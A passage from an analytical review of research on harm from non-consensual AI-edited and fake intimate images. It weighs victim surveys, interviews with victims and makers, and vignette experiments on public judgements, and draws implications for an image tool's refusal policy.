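No published study compares fakes with real images while holding other factors equal. The data for one may exist, since 8% of Umbach and colleagues' sample is around 1,300 people, but the published harm figures don't separate out fakes. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research before conducting their own interviews. In that research, victimization rates among adults ranged from about 1.8% to 14.1%, and they found that researchers still didn't understand well enough whether fakes do a distinct kind of harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about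 whether AI-made abuse images cause children a distinct pattern of trauma. A scoping review, *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, attributes part of the difficulty to studies that mix fakes with "revenge pornography".

The evidence on sharing comes from a small number of written comments. Umbach and colleagues' list of harms had no "no impact" option, so some people chose "other" and explained. Of 274 such answers, 74% described no impact, and a common reason was that the image was never shared. A Dutch woman wrote that the man had kept all the footage to himself, so she didn't think it was a problem. A Polish woman was "terrified that the material would be made public to a wider group of people". These answers suggest that sharing matters a good deal to some victims, and that fear of it can hurt others even if it never happens. But they come from people who chose to write something,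 and most of them were probably describing real images.

These surveys don't compare the harm from fake nudes with the harm from pictures that are only sexualized. They also define fake intimate images differently. Steel asked about naked images, which excludes a woman edited into a bikini, while Thorn's definition covers "sexually suggestive" material, which might include her.

Several surveys record who was responsible. Umbach and colleagues found that most victims knew the perpetrator and that almost half named a current or former partner. Fowler describes fakes of friends, exes and classmates. An AI edit that undresses an ex-partner is therefore a realistic test case, but these sources don't show whether a fake hurts more when it comes from an ex than from a stranger, because nobody reported harm separately for the two.

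Incogni came closest to a comparison by feature, because it asked women how badly each type of abuse had affected them. Sixty-seven per cent of those who had experienced "revenge porn", meaning the sharing of intimate images without consent, called the impact severe or significant. This was the highest share for any type, compared with a little over 40% for trolling and for harassment in online games. So women seem to suffer more from having intimate images shared than from ordinary online hostility. But the gap can't be assigned to any one feature, because the images are sexual, they can reach people the victim knows, and an ex-partner often shared them. Revenge porn also usually involves a real picture.

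### Victims who never find out

These surveys miss fake nudes that the maker kept private, because the people shown don't know the images exist. Asking makers gives some idea of how many images the surveys miss. In Umbach and colleagues' first paper, 1.0% of adults admitted creating a pornographic deepfake, and 0.7% admitted posting or sending one. Thorn found 24 young people who had made fake nudes of someone else, and 27% of them, six or seven people, said they had never shared them. That is too few for a reliable percentage, but it shows that hidden fakes exist. Makers also have reasons to lie. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* quotes the lead researcher's view that the survey may understate such behaviour because teenagers are reluctant to admit it. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*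 describes a newer survey that asked about 7,200 adults in Australia, the UK and the US how often they had shared a fake or altered sexual image without permission.

In Umbach and colleagues' first paper, men were 2.2 times as likely as women to say someone had made a deepfake of them, and 1.9 times as likely to report a threat. Yet the Grok images that Fontana and colleagues studied mostly showed women, as did the deepfake pornography of European politicians that Shultz and colleagues found. Fakes that their targets never discover may help explain the difference. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers, whose victims always find out, often target men. Women may be less likely to find out if men make fakes of them for private use or to show one another. Umbach and colleagues also note that many online fakes show actresses and singers, who rarely answer opinion polls. A company that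 relied on surveys alone could therefore conclude that men need more protection, even though it would conclude that women do if it looked at the images.

Surveys miss people who never find out about fake images of themselves, so they undercount victims. They also overstate the average harm per image, because the people they miss suffer least. For a company that refuses edits in order to prevent distress, this overstatement matters more than the undercount. On Benn's view, images that people never discover still wrong them, and the missing victims matter as much as the rest.

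### Edits that nobody asks about

Most of these researchers asked only about sexual images. A teenager whose classmates shared a photo of him edited to look beaten would have nothing to report to Thorn or Steel, and nor would a woman whose headscarf someone had edited out, unless she considered the result sexual. The surveys therefore can't show that sexual edits hurt people more than other edits, which is the evidence Räsänen's challenge calls for. The UN and Incogni definitions are broad enough to include the teenager's photo, but neither set of results separates sexual fakes from the rest.

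A better survey is feasible. It could ask people whether anyone had edited a photo of them without permission, what the edit changed, who saw it and how much distress it caused. Suppose that 60% of people shown in fake nudes reported serious distress, against 40% of people edited into bikinis. Researchers would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each kind of edit had happened to 1% of the population, they would have to survey about 9,500 people, slightly fewer than Incogni did. They would need more if some people answered carelessly, so it would be worth asking each person to describe the picture.

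## Interviews with victims and with people who made fakes

People who learn that someone has made or shared an intimate picture of them often fear that more people will see it, and some withdraw from friends, family and the internet. Surveys can count distressed victims, but interviews better show how the distress develops. In interviews with researchers, many people who had made fakes played down the harm.

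*'It's Torture for the Soul'* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, 25 each in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 67 were women and 51 were under 30. The interviews took place between November 2017 and July 2018, when deepfakes were new, and very few of the victims had appeared in altered pictures. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 victims and 10 makers of fakes in Australia in June 2024. It focuses on what happened and why, and gives less detail on the effects. The evidence on the later stages of harm therefore comes mostly from people whose pictures were real.

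### Finding out

Most of the victims in the Australian study learned about the fake from the person who made it, or from friends and relatives. Taylor (all the names are pseudonyms) was at work when people began messaging her about an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Someone had posted her own photos there alongside fakes that put her face on another woman's body. A stranger emailed Poppy a link to a website where someone had posted a fake of her.

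Victims can learn of fakes that were never published, because a maker can send the picture only to the person it shows. People also discover private fakes by accident. Döring and Le (2026), who classify online posts about deepfake pornography, quote someone who had discovered that their boyfriend was making it of their friends and family. Those friends and relatives might never have found out otherwise.

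Many of the people McGlynn and colleagues interviewed divided their lives into before and after the abuse, which the researchers call social rupture. One of them, Anna, changed her hair colour and put on a lot of weight so that people would not recognise her from the videos. A fake made from someone's own photo usually keeps their face, so it could cause the same fear of being recognised.

### Fear of further sharing

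Maya did not think all the pictures could ever be deleted. Stephen checked his phone so often that it affected his work, and others regularly searched pornography sites for images of themselves. McGlynn and colleagues call this "constancy". Each new viewing can feel like the abuse happening again, and the victim cannot confirm that every copy is gone.

The interviewees mostly described real pictures, but a fake could cause the same fear, since it is just as easy to copy. People can feel this fear even when nobody has shared the picture. Every time Heather received a message, she wondered whether it was someone telling her that the pictures were finally out. Louise took an overdose after someone threatened to send sexual images, and when she was interviewed she still did not know whether the person would carry out the threat.

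Threats were common in the Australian study too. Eight of the 15 victims said someone had threatened to make a fake of them, and seven said someone had threatened to share one. A friend told Zara that he could edit a photo and say she had sent it to him, and that nobody would know it was fake. Realism matters here because the threat works only if other people would believe the picture, but the picture doesn't have to exist yet. An image tool that refuses the edit therefore can't prevent such a threat, although threats might become less credible if most tools refused.

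Victims do not always know the person who made the fake. Four of the victims described something like blackmail by people they had met online. Lincoln ended a video call with a stranger who tried to get him to undress. The stranger then took a shirtless photo from his Facebook page, turned it into a nude and demanded money. Lincoln refused, and the picture reached at least one of his friends.

### Blame and withdrawal

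Other people's reactions often made things worse. Amara received racist and misogynist insults and was told that she had asked for it. Tia feared so-called honour-based violence. Several women said the worst part was their family finding out, or the thought of them finding out. Faith cut off friends and family and stayed at home. Lucy largely gave up her online presence because she feared that people who had seen the pictures would contact her. Some women came to distrust men in general.

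It is harder to say how much of this would follow from a fake. People blame victims of real leaks partly for having posed, and they would blame the victim of a fake for that only if they believed it was real. Taylor's fake account could easily have led people to make that mistake. But Rana Ayyub received a flood of abuse over a video that few people thought was real, so a fake can lead to abuse even when most people don't believe it. Flynn and colleagues report one clear case of withdrawal after a threat to make a fake, in which Zara was too embarrassed to go to the police and didn't want to tell anyone. Three other victims went to the police, who took no action but advised Kim to get a new phone number and Talia to delete the photo.

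The table sets out what each step seems to require, judging by these cases.

| Step | Must the picture look real? | Must someone share it? | Must the victim know the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | No | No, but the victim must see it or hear of it | No |
| Fear of further sharing | Not necessarily, but a believable fake makes a stronger threat | No, a threat is enough | No |
| Blame from others | It helps, but people also abuse victims of obvious fakes | Yes, or the victim must expect it | No |
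| Withdrawal | Unclear | No, fear of exposure can be enough | No, but it may affect whom they stop trusting |

McGlynn and colleagues report that the harms did not differ "to any great extent" between victims whose abuser was a current partner and those whose abuser was an ex, a friend, a colleague or a stranger. If so, a refusal policy gains little by asking how the user knows the person in the photo. But the researchers looked for themes and did not measure distress on a scale, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Just under a third of the 75 victims also suffered domestic abuse, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the picture from that of the relationship.

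### What makers say

The ten makers in the Australian study were eight men and two women aged 22 to 53. A recruitment company found them in its database of people willing to take part in research. All ten had made and shared fakes, and seven had also committed image-based sexual abuse with real pictures.

Some people who made fakes wanted revenge. After a break-up, Eugene used his ex-partner's Facebook photos to create fake profiles on three dating apps, with fake nudes in private folders that he opened to anyone who contacted him. Jesse sent fakes of a woman he had been involved with at work to WhatsApp groups of their colleagues, and to a group that included her adult daughter. He said he knew at the time that he might hurt the woman. Flynn and colleagues found this motive only where a relationship had ended or the victim had turned someone down.

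Others were curious about the technology. Nova described a "buzz" at being able to make a fake, and Malik found how easy it was "quite scary". Curiosity was rarely the only motive, since all the makers later shared what they made.

Approval from friends was another common theme. Luca made fakes of male friends in sexual acts with other men for their bucks' parties (stag parties), and had some printed on T-shirts. Idris made fakes of a friend whom others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay". Louis said that sharing real pictures of women had been a way to boast of a conquest, whereas when he shared fakes, his friends admired his skill.

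Several makers accepted that fakes could do harm but didn't think theirs had. Idris thought harmful fakes were malicious and made to look real, while harmless ones were clearly jokes. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and passed around pictures from the OnlyFans account of a member's ex-girlfriend. The group decided that the pictures were "fair game" because she had put them online herself. Publishing them didn't mean she consented to the edits, and Deon admitted that nobody had really considered her side.

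Flynn and colleagues explain this with a 1957 theory by the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza about how people justify acts they know others condemn. They may deny that anyone was hurt, for example, or say that the victim deserved it. The same pattern appears with other kinds of image-based abuse. eSafety's *Image-based abuse perp motivations*, which draws on interviews with 16 perpetrators and 12 professionals who work with them, reports that the perpetrators showed little remorse and tended to blame the victim.

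The theory is less convincing when Flynn and colleagues apply it to victims. Someone sent round a fake nude of Emilia by AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing feature, and her classmates or acquaintances may have seen it. She called it "a very stupid joke that went too far". The researchers think such remarks may be a way of coping. They may be right, but if researchers believe victims who report serious harm and assume that those who report little are minimising it, no answer could count as evidence that a fake did little harm.

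### How many people admit it, and why

Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but a larger survey published by Umbach and four colleagues in 2026 gives some idea. According to PsyPost, the market research company Sago recruited 7,231 adults from its online panels, about 2,400 each in Australia, the UK and the US. The researchers chose these countries for their high traffic to deepfake pornography. They asked respondents how often they had made, shared or threatened to share a fake or digitally altered sexual image of another adult without permission.

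Overall, 3.2% said they had done at least one of these things using AI. The rate was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. With samples of equal size, the unweighted total would be about 4.1%, so the researchers probably weighted by population, which gives the US most of the influence. A further 1.4% had done at least one of these things without AI, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved. Another 0.3% had threatened to share an altered picture that didn't exist.

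In the earlier ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 1.8% of respondents admitted making, sharing or threatening to share deepfake pornography. The lower figure doesn't show that the behaviour has since become more common, because the countries and the questions were different. An older survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, cited by Flynn and colleagues, put the figure at about 8% for digitally altered images of any kind. As with surveys of victims, the result depends heavily on what the question covers.

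People most often said they made fakes to experiment with the technology or show off. The most common reason for sharing them was "for fun/as a joke". The table shows PsyPost's figures for two reasons that were more hostile or money-driven.

| Reason | People who made fakes | People who shared them |
|---|---|---|
| To destroy the person's reputation | 22% | 26% |
| For financial gain | 12% | 20% |

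These percentages come from small groups. Applying each country's rates to its sample suggests that only about 290 of the 7,231 respondents admitted anything, and fewer admitted making or sharing fakes. Careless answers also distort the percentages. If 1% of all respondents ticked the wrong box, that is about 72 people, or a quarter of the apparent perpetrators. Real perpetrators also have a reason to give "a joke" as their motive rather than "revenge". RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* describes what appears to be the research project behind the survey, and lists Google, which makes image tools, as the funder.

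Respondents most often targeted current or former sexual partners. Flynn and colleagues found few such cases, but they recruited only 25 people and acknowledge that this may reflect a flaw in their sample. Among respondents who shared fakes, 56% had shared one of a man and 41% one of a woman. This offers another explanation for why men are more likely than women to report in surveys that someone made a deepfake of them. Men like Luca and Idris make fakes of their friends, and a man is likely to find out about a picture of him that his friends are laughing at.

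### Why a rule based on intent would miss most fakes

An image tool that refused only users who wanted to destroy someone's reputation or make money would stop at most 34% of the people who made fakes in this survey and 46% of those who shared them, even if it could identify every such user. The percentages would be lower if some people had both motives. Some of the others may have wanted revenge or control, but PsyPost doesn't give figures for those motives. Real tools would stop fewer people, since users who want to hurt someone have no reason to say so.

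A joke can also be hostile. The joke in Idris's pictures was that his friend seemed gay, so it relied on humiliating him. Emilia thought the person responsible in her case had meant no serious harm, but she still didn't find it funny. People also usually have more than one motive. In their review of earlier research, *The Predictors, Motivations, and Characteristics of Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, Parton and Rogers (2025) note that this has made it hard for governments to write laws that require a single identifiable intent.

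Makers who say that nobody was hurt may sometimes be right. Flynn and colleagues did not interview the friends on Luca's T-shirts, and the makers and victims they did interview described different incidents. Some of Luca's friends may have been amused, as some male victims in the surveys were. But they learned of the joke only after the pictures existed, and Luca could have asked them first.

### The case for taking motive into account

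Motive may still affect how much damage a fake does, because it affects what the maker does with it. Jesse chose an audience of colleagues and family, probably the most painful one available. Eugene impersonated his ex to strangers. Someone who is only testing a tool has less reason to do either. A blackmailer has to frighten the victim. Stella's ex-partner made fakes of her while she was leaving him and used them to humiliate her in front of her family. She thought he did it for control.

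In *Shattering Lives and Myths*, their report on the British interviews, McGlynn, Rackley and Johnson conclude that control and misogyny motivate perpetrators in general. This seems too strong as a claim about fakes, because it rests on victims' accounts of other people's motives, mostly in cases involving real pictures. It also fits poorly with the accounts of makers who say they were curious or showing off. But the victims' and makers' accounts are closer than they look. Louis told his interviewer that his group wasn't "anti-women", yet he described friends who admired his editing of a woman's picture and never objected to his sending it.

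Hostile motives therefore probably make the harm worse on average, mainly through sharing, threats and repetition. That is a good reason for longer sentences, since a court can examine what the defendant did afterwards. But an image tool shouldn't carry out a request because the user seems friendly. It has no record of what the user does later, and a picture made out of curiosity can still be on the user's phone when the relationship ends.

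A user's stated motive is more useful as a reason to refuse an edit than as a reason to allow it. If a user asks for bruises on a classmate's face and adds that it's to scare her, the explanation reveals an intent that the photo could not. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence, because a malicious user can type the same words. But even a hostile motive doesn't always justify refusal. Anyone who puts a politician in a clown costume probably wants to damage the politician's reputation, and refusing for that reason alone would rule out satire.

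### Severe cases and ordinary ones

Interviews can refute claims that harm always requires some particular condition. Louise's overdose shows that a victim can suffer terribly before anyone shares a picture. But interviews can't show how often that happens. People who felt that what happened to them hadn't mattered had little reason to answer the Facebook advertisement for McGlynn and colleagues' study. The same research team acknowledges in a book chapter, *The harms of image-based sexual abuse* (Rackley, Gavey and colleagues), that the abuse may have little impact on some people's lives.

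Flynn and colleagues say that they reached saturation, meaning that further interviews added nothing new on their research questions. This suggests that they found the main motives among people like those they interviewed, but not that four in 15 victims of fakes face blackmail. The makers they interviewed may be unusual too. All ten had shared their fakes, so the study doesn't cover people who keep them private. They also spoke to researchers while the Australian parliament was debating a new offence of sharing such fakes.

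It is even harder to tell which feature of an edit caused the distress. Taylor's fake was sexual, appeared under her name, included her real photos and reached people she knew. We can't tell from her account how she would have felt about a bikini instead of a nude, or an obvious cartoon instead of a plausible photo. To find out, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, which they can't ethically do to real victims. They can do it with written descriptions of imaginary victims, but that measures what onlookers think rather than what victims feel. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, gave such descriptions to 7,231 adults in the same three countries.

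## Experiments on which features people judge unacceptable

A vignette experiment randomly gives people one version of a short story in which only a few details vary. If two versions get clearly different reactions, the detail that changed is almost certainly the reason. The experiments so far show that people condemn sexual fakes much more than non-sexual ones, and that most condemn a sexual fake even before anyone shares it. But these experiments measure disapproval, and the edits people condemn most aren't always the most harmful.

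### Eighteen versions of one story

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 American adults to imagine that someone had used AI to make a realistic video of them, and that they didn't know the video existed. The stories varied in three ways:

- the maker was an intimate partner or a stranger
- the video showed the respondent performing a sexual act, saying something or playing a sport
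- the maker's aim was to harm the respondent, entertainment or sexual pleasure.

Combining two makers, three kinds of content and three aims gave 18 stories. Each respondent read three of them, so about 52 people judged each story. They rated five behaviours on a five-point scale from "totally unacceptable" to "totally acceptable": making the video, sharing it privately (such as in a group chat), posting it publicly, reposting it after receiving it from the maker, and searching for it. They also wrote a short explanation of their rating for making the video.

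Raters objected least when someone's partner, for entertainment, made a video of them playing a sport, but 32% still called it unacceptable. When the partner's video showed them saying something, 45% called it unacceptable. Among the sexual videos, raters objected least to one a partner made for sexual pleasure, but 82% still found it unacceptable. With 52 raters per story, the margins of error are 10 to 13 points, so small differences between stories mean little, but the 50-point gap between the sport video and this sexual video is real.

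These ratings come close to testing Öhman's premise that most people would condemn a fake that its subject never discovers. Most respondents did condemn it, but the stories left open whether the video would stay hidden, so some may have objected to the risk of a leak. One respondent accepted a partner's sexual video "as long as it doesn't get shared".

### How to read the odds ratios

Brigham and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each detail while holding the others constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of people accept an edit, the odds of acceptance are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11.

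The odds ratio for accepting a sports video compared with a sexual one is 13.4. If 10% of people accepted the sexual video, the odds of acceptance would be about 0.11 (10/90). Multiplying by 13.4 gives odds of about 1.49 for the sports video. Dividing those odds by one plus themselves (1.49/2.49) gives an acceptance rate of about 60%, which is six times as high, not 13 times. If 50% accepted the sexual video, the same ratio would imply about 93% for the sports video.

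The table shows the same calculation for the other results. The first five rows are about making the video, and the last four compare making it with doing something else with it.

| Change | Odds ratio | If 10% accept the first version, how many accept the second? |
|---|---|---|
| From a sexual act to playing a sport | 13.4 | 60% |
| From a sexual act to saying something | 5.4 | 38% |
| From intent to harm to entertainment | 18.9 | 68% |
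| From intent to harm to sexual pleasure | 7.4 | 45% |
| From a stranger to an intimate partner | 3.2 | 26% |
| From making to sharing privately | 0.47 | 5% |
| From making to posting publicly | 0.26 | 3% |
| From making to reposting | 0.42 | 4% |
| From making to searching for it | 5.4 | 38% |

These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the sports video runs from 8.0 to 22.5, so the 60% could be between 47% and 71%. The model also estimates how one person's odds change, and percentages across a group of different people usually change less.

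Content and intent affect acceptance more than sharing does here. Replacing a sports video with a sexual one divides the odds of acceptance by about 13 when the video is only made, while posting a video publicly instead of just making it divides them by about 4. The effect of content grows when the video is shared, with the odds ratio between the sports and sexual videos rising to 35 for private sharing and 67 for public posting, though the last estimate is very imprecise.

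The effect of intent is harder to interpret. A story in which the maker wants to harm you strongly implies that the video is harmful, so some of the 18.9 may reflect expected harm rather than a judgement of the motive. Respondents judged making a video for sexual pleasure much less harshly than making one to cause harm, but they made no clear distinction between these motives for sharing, reposting or searching. They seem to allow some leeway for private sexual use, but not once anyone else sees the video.

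### Harmless content made for sexual pleasure

The effect of one detail can also depend on another. When the video showed a sexual act, respondents found entertainment and sexual pleasure about equally acceptable as purposes, but when it showed a sport, they found entertainment much more acceptable. Compared with a stranger's sports video made to cause harm, the odds of accepting one were about 9.5 times as high if it was made for entertainment, but only about 1.7 times as high if it was made for sexual pleasure. If half of people would accept the entertainment version, only about 15% would accept the identical video made for sexual pleasure.

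One respondent said that the idea "just grosses me out, even if it's just sports". Brigham and colleagues attribute this reaction to a mismatch between the content and the purpose. They also write that respondents found the sports video less acceptable than a sexual video made for the same purpose, but their own estimates imply the opposite, with odds of acceptance about four times as high for the sports video. That gap is smaller than when the maker intends harm, where the odds are about 49 times as high for the sports video.

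The two sports videos would look the same, so a rule about sexual content would not distinguish them. An image tool could treat them differently only if the user revealed the purpose, such as by asking to put a colleague in a tennis kit for a private sexual collection. This result comes from one study with few people per story, and none of the other experiments varied content and purpose together.

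### Sexual content

Nobody in Brigham and colleagues' stories had consented, so a lack of consent can't explain why respondents minded the sexual video so much more than the sports video. Räsänen doubted that people who accept consensual pornography can consistently treat a sexual fake as worse than any other fake made without consent. The result partly answers this doubt by showing that people do treat the sexual fake as much worse, but an odds ratio can't show that they are consistent in doing so.

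Every sexual fake in these experiments showed a sexual act, pornography or full nudity. None showed a woman in a bikini or a transparent dress, the edits on which laws and company policies differ. YouGov's polls did cover bikinis, but the question grouped them with underwear and did not mention consent. A better test would show the same woman at the same desk in a coat, in a bikini, in underwear and naked, with a different group rating each picture. If people rated the bikini and the underwear about equally, the line that English law probably draws between them would have little public support.

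### Realism

The main evidence on realism comes from *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021), which tested whether labeling a video as fictional makes people judge it less wrong. In a representative sample of American adults, the label made non-pornographic deepfakes seem substantially less wrong but made no difference for pornographic ones. People were also more lenient about a non-pornographic deepfake if it did not show something inherently damaging to a reputation, such as illegal drug use.

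A label changes what viewers believe without changing how the video looks. Most people would condemn a sexual fake just as strongly if it had a visible label, so they don't seem to think it is wrong because it deceives anyone. This fits what happened to Rana Ayyub. It also raises a problem for the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, because a visible label might put a fake outside the Act's definition.

The result is less relevant to the sexual cartoon of a politician because a cartoon, unlike a labelled deepfake, doesn't look like a recording. It is more helpful for the photorealistic image of a politician in a clown costume. Most people would probably mind that image less if they knew it was a joke, so a visible label might be a reasonable alternative to refusing the edit.

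A follow-up study by Kugler and Pace found that people considered making and spreading deepfake pornography as harmful as spreading real "revenge porn", and slightly more blameworthy. No survey of victims has yet compared the two. None of the later experiments tested labels, so the evidence on labels dates from before ordinary chatbots could edit a photo on request. People may trust labels more or less now that they see so many AI images.

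### Who the picture shows

*Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements* (Fido, Rao and Harper, 2022) reported two British experiments, with 290 and 364 people. In the first experiment's scenario, a person is attracted to someone who isn't available, makes fake pornographic videos of them and shares these with friends. The victim was either a barista or a celebrity, and either a man or a woman. Respondents judged how far the victim was to blame, how criminal the behaviour was and how much harm it did. They were consistently more lenient when the victim was a celebrity, and when the victim was a man.

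Henry and colleagues' survey of 7,231 adults also found that respondents considered fakes of intimate partners more unacceptable than fakes of celebrities. This leniency about celebrities may extend to behaviour. In an anonymous survey of 213 heterosexual men, described in Scimex's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*, the men were significantly more willing to make sexual fakes of a celebrity than of someone they knew. People are therefore most forgiving about fakes of celebrities, whose photos are the easiest to find and who already appear in many online fakes.

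The findings of Henry and colleagues and Brigham and colleagues seem to conflict because their surveys asked different questions. Henry and colleagues compared partners with celebrities as targets, while Brigham and colleagues compared a partner with a stranger as the maker of a video of the respondent. Respondents to the Brigham survey were more accepting of a video made by a partner, but this difference disappeared if the partner meant harm. It was also mostly confined to men, for whom having a partner as the maker multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 6, compared with less than 2 for everyone else. A few respondents, mostly men, said they would be flattered. Others thought a partner's fake was worse because it betrayed their trust.

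Neither study asked about ex-partners. An image tool that counted "she's my girlfriend" in the user's favour would rely on a judgement people make only about partners with good intentions.

The largest experiment on the victim's identity is reported in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, by Eaton, Scott and colleagues. In November 2024, they showed each of 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia one of six AI-generated nudes of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man, none of whom was a real person. Respondents had to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from social media, used an app to undress the person and posted the result on the same platform.

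Respondents in Eaton and colleagues' study rated the harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for making the image was 4.17 if it showed a woman and 4.04 if it showed a man, and the averages for sharing it were 4.22 and 4.07. These gaps are consistent with the earlier British result but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The first British experiment found that people blamed male victims a little more, but Eaton and colleagues, with more than six times as many respondents, found no significant difference in blame.

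The victim's race made no difference overall. But American respondents rated making the image as less harmful to the Black woman (3.78) than to the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). The researchers had predicted this before collecting the data, based on stereotypes of Black women as promiscuous or less vulnerable, so the result is less likely to be a fluke than if they had noticed the pattern afterwards. They found no similar difference in Britain or Australia.

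### Sharing

The best-replicated finding is that people judge a fake more harshly if its maker shares it. In the second British experiment, people judged a fake less harshly if the maker kept it for private sexual use than if the maker also shared it. The American results two years later showed the same, as did those of Henry and colleagues in 2026, across three countries.

Most respondents objected to making a fake, not only to sharing it. Across the 18 American stories, the median share who objected was 89.5% for making the video and about 94% for sharing it, though the first figure had little room to rise. Defending an image tool that undresses people on the grounds that the results may stay private therefore means rejecting what most respondents thought.

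Respondents in Eaton and colleagues' study rated making an image and sharing it as almost equally harmful, with ratings that differed by about 0.05 points or less. This may not mean that people hardly distinguish the two, because all the respondents imagined an image that somebody had posted. It would be hard to rate the harm of making such an image without thinking about what happened next.

People may also be too trusting about private use. In interviews for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), a woman described making kissing and hugging videos with her boyfriend in an AI app, for fun. After they separated and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband, and she feared that it would end her marriage. She had agreed to make the videos, and they were not very explicit. People judge an image more leniently when a vignette specifies that it is "for personal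 use only", but nobody can know that when a real image is made, so the leniency doesn't carry over to real requests.

### Consent

None of these experiments compared an edit made with consent with the same edit made without it. Brigham and colleagues come closest, because they also asked about real intimate images. Of the 154 people who rated a sexual fake secretly made by a partner, none thought it totally acceptable, but 116 thought it totally acceptable for partners to make real intimate images together by agreement. The two cases differ in several ways, including whether the images are real and whether the person knows about them, but the result suggests that most of these people had no objection to sexual images as such.

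The written explanations are consistent with this. Lack of consent was the most common reason for calling a video unacceptable, ahead of possible harm. One respondent wrote that "my body and how it looks belongs to me". People who thought it more important to establish consent before sex were also less accepting of fakes. The most common reason for calling a video acceptable, however, was that it would do no harm, so people who approved and people who disapproved often used different standards.

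Eaton and colleagues' questions about blame also bear on whether posting a photo implies consent. One statement was that people who post a photo online give up the right to decide whether someone makes it into a deepfake. Agreement with this and two similar statements about creating deepfakes averaged about 2.4 out of 5, where 3 is the midpoint. Americans agreed somewhat more than Britons or Australians, but most people in all three countries probably rejected the "fair game" argument that Deon's group used.

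It would be useful to measure how much less people object to an edit when the person shown has agreed to it. If consent removed nearly all objection to a nude edit, a tool that refuses every such request would be refusing mainly because it can't verify consent, and a reliable way to verify it would be worth building. If many people still objected, they would be objecting to something other than a lack of consent.

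### Does disapproval track harm?

Kugler and Pace used people's ratings of harm to argue that American courts should treat bans on deepfake pornography like bans on revenge porn. Their argument works only if onlookers can judge how much a fake harms the person depicted, and there are several reasons to doubt that they can.

Public opinion and the evidence on harm differ most clearly over searching for fakes. People object to it least, although an image does harm largely through people looking at it. Across the 18 American stories, the median share who objected to someone looking for the video was only 53%. But victims of image-based sexual abuse told McGlynn and colleagues that each new viewing can feel like the abuse happening again. Brigham and colleagues make a similar point, and suggest that people online may feel less responsible because they are one of many viewers.

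In *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. They found that 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but most thought other crimes, such as having a phone stolen, were more harmful. In a press release, *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), the National Police Chiefs' Council contrasts this with research in which victims describe effects like those of sexual assault and rape. The council says the public may not understand the damage, partly because the images don't seem real.

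That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because interviews and clinical studies tend to attract people who have suffered badly. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, nearly four in ten victims of image-based sexual abuse reported none of the listed harms, whereas almost every victim of phone theft loses something. The public could therefore be roughly right about the harm of a typical fake but badly underestimate the worst ones. A fair test would ask people who have experienced both crimes which was worse.

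Crest Advisory, the consultancy that ran the survey, told Ofcom that the survey's design did not justify generalising the results to the wider population, even though the police described it as nationally representative. About 100 respondents said they had been victims of a sexual deepfake, and half of those said they had reported it to the police. The National Police Chiefs' Council says that only 4% of people who report abuse to Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline also go to the police. These are different groups of people, but the gap in reporting rates is so large that some of the 100 may have answered carelessly or as a joke.

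Ratings of harm from the same images also depend on who gives them. In the three-country experiment, men rated the harm from making an image at 3.98 on average, and women rated it at 4.23. This 0.25-point gap is nearly twice the gap between ratings for female and male victims. Americans gave lower ratings than Britons or Australians. In the first British experiment, people with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, saw less harm, although the correlations were weak.

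The belief that women suffer more than men has some support from victims, since women in Umbach and colleagues' survey reported harm to their mental health more often. The American belief that a Black woman suffers less has no such support in the victim surveys. A company that based its refusal policy on average ratings of harm would give Black women less protection because of a stereotype. It could also give celebrities less protection, since people may think abuse comes with fame and judge them to be less harmed.

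It's also possible that people don't really estimate harm when a survey asks them to. In the first British experiment, ratings of harm and criminality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. People may think fakes should be criminal because they do harm, but they may also rate harm highly to express disapproval. In that case, the ratings add little to the intuition they are meant to replace.

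Brigham and colleagues asked people to imagine videos of themselves, which is better than asking about strangers, but people can be wrong about how they would react. In Thorn's survey, for example, far more non-victims expected to confide in their family than victims had done. Harper, one of the researchers behind the British experiments, acknowledged that they had not captured the victim's voice, according to PsyPost (2022).

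### Why public judgement still matters

The experiments are still useful to a company that has to write a refusal policy. An image tool can't get permission from the person in a photo, but the company can use surveys to estimate how likely that person is to object. Brigham and colleagues' ratings estimate this directly because respondents judged videos of themselves. If at least 82% of people would object to a partner making a sexual fake of them, the company should assume that the person shown objects unless it has evidence otherwise. De Ruiter's right to digital self-representation also depends on what that person would object to, and onlookers' mistakes about harm don't affect it.

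The estimate is less helpful for ordinary edits. About a third of respondents objected to even the mildest story, the partner's sports video. If a tool refused everything that a third of people would mind, it might refuse to put a friend on a tennis court for a birthday card. A company would have to decide what share of people must object before its tool refuses an edit. That share should probably be lower for edits that do serious damage when unwanted, and identifying those edits again requires evidence of harm.

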